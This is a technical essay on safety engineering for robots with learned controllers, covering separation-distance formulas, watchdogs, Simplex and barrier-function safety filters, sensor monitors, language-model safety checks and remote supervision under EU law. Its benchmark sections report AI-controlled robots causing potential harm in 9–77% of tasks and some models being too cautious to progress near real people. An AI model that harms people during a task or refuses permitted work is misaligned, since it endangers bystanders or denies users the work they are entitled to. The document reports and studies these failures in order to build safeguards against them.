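Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms:

- **Sh** is the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped. At a constant speed vh, it is vh × (Tr + Ts).
- **Sr** is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, or vr × Tr at speed vr.
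- **Ss** is the robot's braking distance. If it slows at a steady rate, its average speed while braking is half of vr, so Ss = vr × Ts / 2.
- **C** is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- **Zd** is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- **Zr** is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds. The allowance for C, Zd and Zr together is 0.2 m.

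| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m |
| Sr | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 m |
| Ss | 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 | 0.2 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | assumed | 0.2 m |
| **S** | | **1.3 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot are still approaching each other at full speed. If a human with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds had to start the brakes, the total would be about 4.9 m. Halving the robot's speed, with equally hard braking, reduces the total from 1.3 m to 0.78 m.

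The result is only as accurate as its inputs. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, note that if nothing measures the person's speed, engineers must assume 1.6 m/s at distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s closer in. They also show why engineers shouldn't use the average delay. To time a camera system, they had the robot's controller flash a light bulb and measured how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice.

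Optimistic inputs can shrink the distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person in its small workspace approaches at no more than 0.8 m/s. With the paper's other figures and steady braking, the formula gives about 0.35 m at that speed and about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s. The lower speed may be realistic for someone seated at a bench, but not for someone who trips towards the bench.

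The formula used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but is now in Annex L of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. ISO (2025) lists the annex as normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard must apply the formula. The standard excludes hazards from the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms or driverless trucks, so Annex L does not formally cover a warehouse robot driving down an aisle, although the same physics applies. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

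### When the stop command is lost

A scanner or button that is not on the robot has to send its commands to it. If the robot stops only when it receives a "stop" message, it will keep running when the radio link fails. Safety engineers instead use a steady stream of messages that permit the robot to run. A timer on the receiving side, called a watchdog, stops the robot if the messages cease for longer than a set time. Sequence numbers and checksums let the receiver reject old or damaged messages. EU law similarly requires that a failed wireless connection or a power cut neither lead to a hazardous situation nor prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command.

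A shorter watchdog limit would save space, but brief radio interference would stop the robot more often. In the humanoid cell that Ding and colleagues built, radio messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog waited up to 192. A person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s close 0.1 m in 39 milliseconds and 0.5 m in 192. Ding and colleagues kept their robot within range of one wireless access point because switching between access points adds delay, but a warehouse fleet can rarely do this.

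### Machines that cannot simply stop

All of this assumes that cutting the power makes a machine harmless, but a humanoid needs power to balance and can fall without it. Its stop relies on a balancing program instead of the two contactors that made the reference emergency stop so reliable, and nobody has established how often that program fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues can therefore calculate the reliability of their light curtain and safety computer, but not of the complete stop.

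Braking too hard may also make the robot lose its balance beyond recovery. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride, and the safe distance must assume the worst moment. The worst delays in the cell add up to about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 m, and the whole cell measures only 3 m by 1.5 m. The formula for placing light curtains, which Drives and Controls gives in its 2024 version, has no term for a hazard that moves towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues had to limit where the robot could go and how fast.

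No international safety standard specifically for robots that need active control to stay upright is in force yet. According to the original proposal for one, hosted by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots of this kind. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, which is an early stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records a parallel European project that started in January 2026. The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, and a second part on installing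 the robots is still to come.

China may have binding rules sooner. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed that the country should have a hundred or more important standards for these machines by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models by July. On 2 December it announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and is about whether to write these standards, so manufacturers do not yet have requirements to build to.

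Until such standards exist, a buyer should treat a humanoid's stop function as unproven and keep people out of the area the robot could reach or fall into. This gives up much of the advantage of a robot built to work where people do, but an engineer can justify a larger fenced area with existing methods.

A driverless car can stop without falling, but it may then be in the path of other traffic. Suppose it halts in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 m/s, sees it from 100 m away. If that driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², they need 120 m to stop, so they hit the car at about 15 m/s. To reach a safer place instead, the driverless car needs working steering and perception. The Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping do not apply here, because road vehicles are outside its scope.

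### False stops and bypassing

A safety check that stops a machine too often is itself a hazard, because it gives staff a reason to disable it. If dust makes a scanner halt a line 30 times a shift and each restart takes a minute, the staff lose half an hour. Someone may tape over a gate switch, or redraw a scanner's field in software so that it no longer covers a busy walkway. The software change isn't visible on the shop floor. In the May 2019 pallet accident, the vehicle's software excluded an area until someone marked it as free, and the vehicle then entered it.

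EU law requires that protective devices "not be easy to by-pass". Where possible, they must also allow essential work such as maintenance without anyone disabling them, which reduces the motive for bypassing them. If a machine has to run with a guard open, a selector must block all other operating modes. The machine may then move only in reduced-risk conditions and while someone holds down a control. The machine must also record evidence of changes to its software or configuration. ISO 10218 adds checksums that reveal altered safety settings, and guidance on preventing bypassing at stations where people load and unload parts by hand.

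These measures make bypassing harder but don't reduce false stops. One remedy is to fit the protected zone more closely to the danger. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaced a fixed stop zone with spheres around each part of the arm that grow as it speeds up and shrink as it slows. Safety stops still added 11% to production time, but a conventional method that slowed the robot according to distance added more.

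Another way to shorten the safe distance is to make the sensor more selective. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to distinguish people from driverless vehicles, so that a robot arm can work closer to a passing cart. This depends on correct recognition, and they note that clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. If the system mistook a well-covered worker for a cart, the arm would keep only the shorter distance. If the recognition uses a trained model, the check also loses the simplicity that made it trustworthy, and engineers have to test it as they would a learned controller.

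Waiting for an extra laser sweep to rule out dust avoids this risk, but in the worked example, each extra sweep adds about 9 cm to the separation distance on a scanner that makes 30 sweeps a second. Anyone who increases the number of sweeps should enlarge the protective field to match.

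## Checking a learned controller while it runs

A gate switch or laser scanner responds to what is near a machine, regardless of what the learned controller is doing. This works well for keeping people out of a robot cell, but badly for an arm that has to reach between glasses on a table. A protective field around the arm would stop it constantly, and a scanner cannot detect whether a cup holds water or hot oil. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which are programs that check the learned controller's inputs, its commands or their predicted effects during operation.

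A controller with a high success rate still needs these checks, because a robot can put a pot on the right burner and knock something over on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark, controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes.

### A simpler controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller proposes each command, a monitor checks it, and a simpler trusted controller takes over if the monitor rejects it. The trusted controller may do very little, such as brake in a straight line. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists earlier uses in pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars.

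The design suits learned controllers because engineers only have to verify the small parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that focuses most of the verification on the trusted controller, the monitor and the switching logic. A machine can then use an advanced controller that nobody could certify by itself. Negri proposes a separate safety program of this kind for Amazon's warehouse robots.

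Deciding when to switch is difficult because if the monitor waits until the machine is about to break a safety limit, the trusted controller may have no time left to prevent it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if the machine satisfies every safety limit at that moment, and recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a stack of pallets 0.8 m away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything. But it needs 1.0 m to stop when braking at 2 m/s², so its state is not recoverable and switching controllers can no longer prevent the collision.

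The monitor must switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable, but it only checks at intervals. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor therefore calculates in every control cycle where the proposed command would take the machine by the next check. It lets the command through if that state is recoverable and otherwise switches to the trusted controller at once.

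Suppose the same robot has a cycle of 0.1 seconds, its brakes respond immediately, and the pallets are 1.25 m away. If the learned controller proposes to hold the speed at 2 m/s, the robot will be 1.05 m away at the next check and can still stop in time, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller proposes to speed up to 2.1 m/s, the robot will be about 1.04 m away but will need 1.10 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes.

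This calculation depends on knowing what the trusted controller can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. If a wet floor halved the robot's braking to 1 m/s², it would need 2.0 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a monitor using the dry-floor figure would switch too late. Engineers can assume the worst floor everywhere, but then the trusted controller takes over often and the robot does less work. The region is even harder to describe for a humanoid, so Sun and colleagues trained a program to estimate whether a stop would succeed.

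*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the trusted controller run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the learned controller, an operating system crash can disable all three. *S3A* describes a version that moves the monitor and the trusted controller to a separate chip.

Without a rule for handing control back to the learned controller, the robot may switch back and forth between controllers, lurching towards the pallets and braking again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* sets a dwell time, a minimum period under the trusted controller that lets the robot settle first. A timer is reasonable after a close approach to a shelf, but it is not enough after a close approach to a person, who may still be lying in front of the robot when the time is up.

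### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

Simplex replaces the whole command even if only part of it is dangerous. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows the drawback in an experiment where a robot arm moves a bag that spills if lifted. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that switched controllers limited the lifting but hardly let the arm move the bag. Another filter removed only the unsafe part of each command, and the arm slid the bag along the table.

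That version used a control barrier function. This is a number, h(x), that engineers calculate from the machine's state x, such as its position. They define it so that h is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle, h can be the distance minus 0.5 m. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

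dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The constant α, in units of "per second", sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin. A robot with plenty of margin may approach fast, and one close to the limit must approach slowly. With α = 1 per second and a stationary obstacle, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
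| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Even if the learned controller always drives at the highest permitted speed, the margin shrinks at a rate proportional to what remains. Starting from 1.5 m, it is 0.55 m after one second and 0.07 m after three, and in theory it never reaches zero. The core of the safety proof is that if h starts at or above zero and the machine always satisfies the condition, h never falls below zero.

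When the learned controller proposes a command u₀ that breaks the condition, the filter chooses the closest command that satisfies it. This is the command u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh. Suppose a robot is 1 m from an obstacle straight ahead, and the controller proposes 1.2 m/s forward and 0.4 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s but leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because at that moment sideways motion does not reduce the distance to the obstacle. The robot can therefore keep moving around it.

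α must be small enough that the robot can brake as hard as the speed limit requires. A robot that follows the limit exactly must slow down at a rate of α times its speed. With α = 1 and a speed of 1.5 m/s, that is 1.5 m/s², which is achievable for a robot that can brake at 2 m/s². With α = 2, the robot would be allowed to travel at 3 m/s at a distance of 2 m and would then have to slow down at 6 m/s², three times what its brakes can deliver. The proof would then not hold for the real robot, even though the arithmetic was correct.

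Moving people are harder still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 2 m away, the gap may shrink by only 1.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s. At 1 m it has to back away at 1.1 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition, and the designers must have decided in advance what happens then. (The separation formula for industrial robots avoids this by counting the person's approach from the start.)

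Researchers have recently applied these filters to vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. They ran each setting 20 times with two different models. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter it never did, but one model completed the task in only 5% of its runs and the other in 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the training examples did not cover, and the models could not continue the task from there.

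Huang and colleagues fixed much of this by having people demonstrate the task along several different paths, while keeping the number of demonstrations the same. Success with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%. The filter was still needed after the better training. With it switched off, a robot running one of the better-trained models collided in 20–35% of runs with familiar obstacles and in 50–65% with unfamiliar ones. The low initial success rates matter for safety too, because operators will be tempted to remove a filter that leaves their robot stuck most of the time.

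### What a proof covers

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a barrier filter in simulation with an object that the arm was supposed to leave alone. The filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracked the object by camera. Averaged over six conditions, five of which had the object moving, the arm disturbed it in 65.6% of episodes without the filter and 27.3% with it, counting any displacement of more than a millimetre. Counting only recorded contacts with the robot, the rates were 53.9% and 13.2%. Task success hardly changed. A small physical arm touched the object in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it.

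This is a large improvement, but some collisions still occurred even though the method comes with a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the hazard is stationary, that every position and shape is known exactly, that the system starts from a safe point, and that some command always satisfies the condition. The real system estimated the object's shape from a camera, updated its position four times a second and approximated how the arm's joints would move. If no command satisfied the condition, the program carried out the original command and logged it. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a product would need to stop or switch to a trusted controller. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

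The filter worked better when it had more accurate information about the object. When the object moved 30 cm, the arm disturbed it in 30.3% of episodes if the filter kept using the original position, 22.4% if the camera tracked the object, and 18.4% if the simulator supplied its exact position and shape. Some collisions remained even with perfect information, so sensing errors were not the only cause. In six of 624 episodes, the language model that identifies the hazard named the wrong object, so the filter protected that one instead.

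A proof of this kind holds only if the sensor readings are correct. If a sensor overestimates distance by 0.3 m, a robot with a 0.5 m limit will stop 0.2 m from a person while its calculated h is still zero or more. Engineers can allow for such errors by subtracting the largest expected one from h. With an allowance of 0.3 m, a robot that measures a distance of 1 m may approach at only 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. But an allowance does not help if the camera misses a person altogether, because there is no distance to correct.

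### Monitors for the inputs

Since the other checks depend on the sensors, engineers also monitor the incoming data. For example, they look for input unlike anything in the training data, such as images of a warehouse aisle full of steam. One common method uses a network to summarise each image as a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from those of the training images. Another runs several separately trained networks on the same image and raises an alarm if their outputs differ widely. Both methods measure unfamiliarity rather than danger, so they can flag a harmless new poster on the wall but miss a worker about to step out from behind a shelf, who may look just like thousands of workers in the training images.

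Sensor decay is easier to test for because engineers often know what the reading should be. A robot at its charging station can measure the distance to a fixed plate. If the plate is 1.00 m away and the scanner reads 1.08 m, the scanner needs attention. During a journey, the robot can compare its movement as measured by its wheels and by its scanner. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. The comparison is less useful if the same problem, such as a cloud of dust, affects both sensors.

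Drift is gradual, so each reading may look normal. In Negri's lighting scenario, errors became more than four times as common, but each image was still an ordinary picture of a warehouse. To detect drift, a monitor has to compare averages over days or weeks. It also needs some correct answers to compare with, because a camera system that misses a person does not record the miss. Staff can supply these answers by placing test objects along the route or labelling a sample of images each week.

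All these monitors raise false alarms, and even a tiny error rate becomes noticeable when checks are frequent. A monitor that checks 30 images a second makes about 2.6 million checks a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm once in a million checks, it stops the robot falsely two or three times a day, or about 130 times a day across a fleet of 50 robots. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it delays each stop by 0.07 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.13 m. It also does little about errors that persist from image to image, such as those caused by dirt on the lens.

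A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. An unfamiliar image might only slow the robot down, a failed range check might stop it, and gradual drift might lead to a maintenance request. The response should depend on how soon the problem could hurt someone.

Checks on input can also discard good data. In one of Agarwal's variants, the system repeatedly measured the hazard's position but, to exclude errors, accepted a new measurement only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted one. When the hazard had moved further than that, the check rejected correct measurements and the filter kept using the old position. The system accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes, and its collision rate was 30.1%, practically the same as with no updates.

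### Watching after approval

Many proposed systems for robots check a command only before it starts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested having a separate program continue monitoring during the action. It ran each method through 1,000 simulated trials of an arm on a mobile base. Half of the trials included a command that the robot had no permission to carry out. In the others, a problem arose after a permitted action had begun, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

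The three most complete methods each blocked 96.2% of the unauthorised commands. Two of them made no further checks and detected none of the later problems. The third kept monitoring and detected 61.3% of them, which reduced the share of cases where the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

The 61.3% detection rate is weak evidence of how well real monitors work, however. The simulation decided each detection by a random draw, with the probability set by the researchers to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the environment. Those settings average 60%, so the result mostly reflects them. The detection rate for a person coming close was only 24.8%, because the program reacted to proximity in just one of the four environments. With sensitivity at its maximum, overall detection rose to 96.4%. The paper cites false alarms as the reason for using lower settings, but the researchers did not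 measure how many the higher settings would cause.

The experiment does support the claim that approval in advance cannot deal with later events, such as a person entering the area after the arm has started to move. Measuring how well a monitor would detect that person requires tests with real sensors.

### When the danger is in the meaning

A barrier function can keep a robot arm from touching a bowl of water, but it will not stop the arm from dropping a phone into the bowl unless someone has written a rule about phones and water. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language encounter too many such cases for developers to write a rule for each, so developers have begun to use language and vision models to judge whether an action makes sense.

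The simplest way to give a model safety rules is to write them in plain language at the start of its instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls such rules a constitution. A model that reads the rules may still fail to apply them to what it sees. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They based part of the benchmark on injury reports from American hospitals and had five people judge each scenario. In one part, a model received a picture and a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to objects that the robot could handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6–75% of the 164 cases.

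The leading models identified the likely injury about 92% of the time from written descriptions, but did worse when they had to judge the effect of an action or watch a video. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so these percentages are out of date. The timing test is still informative. The models watched short videos of accidents and had to name the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 1.2 m. Smaller and faster models, which suit a robot better, generally scored lower.

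Current models still make dangerous mistakes when they control robots. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical arm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards the basket. In another, the robot takes a pan off the heat and puts it on a wooden board, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. Harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. These figures include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so they are not injury rates.

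Zhu and colleagues then added three checks, each of which uses the current camera images:

- **Before the task**, a model gives the instruction a safety score and ends the task if the score is too low.
- **Before each action**, it scores the proposed movement. If it rejects the movement, the controller has to plan another.
- **Before an irreversible step**, such as opening the gripper or pouring, it scores that step separately.

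The separate check on irreversible steps is sensible because a robot can reverse an arm movement but not an oil spill. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed at least ten checks, so the researchers switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice. With the checks in place, harm fell for all six controllers, and four caused none on the physical arm. This is promising, but 13 tasks are far too few to show that harm would be rare in a kitchen.

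Some models were also too cautious. They worked smoothly around simulated people but struggled to make progress on the task when a real person was present. This is the same problem as a scanner that stops for dust. If a robot that should hand someone a tool keeps refusing, its users will want a less cautious one. Developers should therefore report how often a semantic check blocks harmless actions, as well as how much harm it prevents.

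Robot developers run their own tests of this kind. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain.

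Having the robot ask for help is useful where it can wait safely. Letting it resume automatically is more questionable, because the model may classify an area as clear when someone is standing outside the sensors' view.

Google DeepMind does not offer these functions as safety devices. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. An earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes a similar function for stopping near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Manufacturers should not treat these functions as safety devices either. A semantic check can reject a foolish plan before the robot moves, but a fast conventional check still has to stop the robot when someone steps in front of it.

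### What the automatic layer must specify

Designers should specify seven things for any check, whether it is a gate switch, a barrier filter or a language model. The example is a hypothetical robot arm that clears trays in a canteen, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The measurement or event that makes the check act | Distance between a person and any part of the arm |
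| Threshold | The value at which it acts, including an allowance for sensor error | 0.6 m, of which 0.1 m is for error |
| Response time | The longest delay before it acts, and before the machine is safe | Braking starts within 0.1 s, arm still within 0.5 s |
| Safe state | What the machine does afterwards, and for how long it can continue | Arm holds its position and keeps its grip on the tray |
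| Restart condition | Who or what allows the machine to resume | Area clear for 5 s, or a staff member after any contact |
| False-stop rate | How often it acts without need, and how anyone knows | At most one per shift, counted from video |
| Tested operating conditions | Where and with whom the other figures hold | Indoor light, adults standing or seated, no steam |

The items depend on each other. If the canteen finds that the arm stops too often and reduces the threshold to 0.4 m, the old response time may no longer be short enough. A false-stop rate measured on a quiet afternoon is weak evidence of the rate during the lunch rush. The specification should also define what the arm does outside the tested conditions. If children visit the canteen and nobody has tested the camera with children, the arm should slow down or stay off until someone has.

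Engineers also need evidence that a check meets its specification, and for rare failures this takes many tests. As a rule of thumb, if a check passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To support a claim that a camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests under realistic conditions without a miss. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or almost seven years for a fleet of 50 robots running day and night.

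Engineers cannot reduce the testing a trained network needs by adding up the failure rates of its parts, as they do for relays and switches. Retraining the network may also invalidate earlier tests, so the specification should state which software version the tests covered, and the manufacturer should repeat the relevant tests before installing a different version.

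## What a supervisor can see, change and stop

An automatic check can stop a robot in front of an obstacle, but it often cannot determine what the robot should do next. If a hospital linen robot halts at a bed left across a corridor, a supervisor, perhaps on another floor, has to decide whether the robot should wait, squeeze past or turn back.

Supervisors are better suited to such decisions than to preventing collisions. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, argues in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that a machine without a driver needs collision protection that does not rely on human intervention. Blaise also warns that safety scanners cannot cover every situation, so sites still depend heavily on measures such as clear working areas, signs and training. A supervisor can add to these measures by keeping the robot out of a corridor where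 people are working.

### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

Article 14 lists the powers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. These powers suit software that gives advice. A suggested diagnosis has no effect if the doctor disregards it, but a robot will still enter a ward if its supervisor only disregards its decision to do so.

**Disregarding** a robot's decision therefore works only if the robot waits for consent, and designers have to choose which decisions should wait.

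**Overriding** means replacing the robot's choice with another. A learned controller may choose a new command many times a second, so an order to avoid a corridor can lose its effect almost immediately unless the software stores it as a lasting restriction. The designers must also decide when the restriction ends. Otherwise, a corridor closed because of a wet floor may stay closed for weeks, while the robots take a longer route past the emergency department.

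**Reversing** is often impossible for a physical action, so the supervisor needs a pause before it instead.

| Action | What reversing it would take | Where a pause helps |
|---|---|---|
| Drive into a corridor | Driving back, if nobody has moved in behind | At the entrance, if people are working inside |
| Set down a heavy load | Lifting it again, which does not heal a crushed foot | Before lowering, if the robot cannot sense the floor below |
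| Let go of a glass bottle | Impossible if it breaks | Before the gripper opens |
| Spray a disinfectant | Impossible | Before the valve opens |

The robot must be in a state it can hold safely when it pauses to ask for permission. If it lifts a pan of hot oil and then requests permission to pour, someone may bump into the robot while it waits. It should send the request while the pan is still on the stove.

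Pausing for approval also takes time. If a robot needs approval for each of the 200 loads it sets down in a shift, and each approval takes 15 seconds, it waits 50 minutes. Designers should require approval only for irreversible actions that could hurt someone and that the automatic checks cannot assess.

A general "undo" button would be dangerous on a moving machine. If a vehicle has trapped someone's foot, backing up may free the foot or injure it further, and the supervisor may not be able to tell which from a camera image.

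**Stopping** a machine that carries things or balances requires a choice of commands. The supervisor of a robot arm might have one command for a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on and the grip closed, and another for a category 1 stop, which ends with the power off. The display should show what each command will do to the load.

### Four forms of remote control

The less a supervisor controls directly, the more delay the system can tolerate. The delays below are rough engineering judgements, not legal limits.

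| Form | Information the supervisor needs | Tolerable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and start only | The machine's position and state, and a view of its surroundings | Under a second for a stop, several seconds for a start | The machine stops in a safe place |
| Choosing among options the machine offers | The obstacle, the path for each option and the reason for the request | Seconds to minutes, if the machine can wait safely | It keeps waiting, then follows its default |
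| Setting a route | A current map, closed areas and places where people are working | Seconds to minutes | It stops, or continues to the next safe waiting place |
| Direct remote driving | Live video covering the path and both sides, and the current delay | A few tenths of a second, at reduced speed | It brakes automatically |

Choosing an option and setting a route are both forms of remote assistance. The machine still steers itself, and its automatic checks respond to anyone who steps into its path. A slow answer from the supervisor usually only delays the machine, but the answer can be out of date when it arrives. If the supervisor approves a path from an image that is three seconds old, a person walking at 1.6 m/s may have moved almost 5 m since the image was taken. The machine should check the path again before it moves and discard any answer older than a set limit.

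The list of options should always include "none of these", because the robot's interpretation of the situation may be wrong. If it has classified a person lying on the floor as a pile of linen, "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" are both wrong. Route-setting software should reject destinations outside the area the manufacturer has approved. The Machinery Regulation requires the instructions for autonomous mobile machinery to specify its intended travel and working areas and its danger zones.

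In direct remote driving, the person controls the speed and steering, so any delay adds to the stopping distance. Suppose a remote driver approaches a corner with 3 m of clear view, reacts in 1.5 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². If video and command delays add 0.3 seconds, the machine can travel at up to about 1.4 m/s and still stop within the 3 m. If they add 1 second, the maximum falls to about 1.1 m/s. The machine should measure the delay continuously and lower its speed limit as the delay grows. Steering is even harder, because the machine has moved by the time the driver's correction takes effect.

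### When the link fails

The Machinery Regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as its driver, and sets different rules for drivers and supervisors. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a specified time. The last condition amounts to a watchdog, and the Regulation lets the manufacturer set its time limit.

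In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* similarly require employers to ensure that remote-controlled equipment that is dangerous in motion stops automatically once it leaves its control range, unless other suitable devices deal with the risk.

A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one. If the video freezes but commands still get through, the supervisor may see an empty corridor and restart the robot towards someone who has since walked in. The display should show the age of each image and go blank when the image is too old to use.

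Reconnection is risky too. If a supervisor presses "start" several times while the link is down, the network may deliver those commands a minute later. EU law forbids an unexpected start when a connection returns, so the robot should discard old commands and wait for a new one.

### The supervisory function in EU law

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date can still be sold afterwards.

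Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which has to meet these conditions:

- **Actions:** the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- **Conditions for acting:** these actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
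- **Information:** the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- **Alerts:** the information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- **Function off:** if the function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate".

The condition about seeing the area is badly drafted. It applies to all the permitted actions, so on a literal reading a failed camera would disable the remote stop when the supervisor has most reason to use it. This fits poorly with other parts of the Regulation, which require the emergency stop to be available at all times and give stop controls priority over start controls. Manufacturers should apply the condition only to starting and moving the machine, and keep the remote stop available whenever the link works.

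The list of actions also leaves out two of the four forms of remote control: choosing among options and setting a route. A manufacturer could argue that giving a robot a new destination is ordinary work planning, not part of the supervisory function. That is plausible for a destination entered before the robot sets off, but less so for an instruction to pass a bed on the left. Direct remote driving may be possible in a separate mode that meets the rules for remote-controlled machinery.

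Section 3.2.4 does not require a person to be at the screen. The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device, and the device can be active in an empty room. Requiring constant watching would be unreasonable, and under the Regulation's own ergonomic principles, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. But a machine can at least require someone to log in and to confirm from time to time that they are available.

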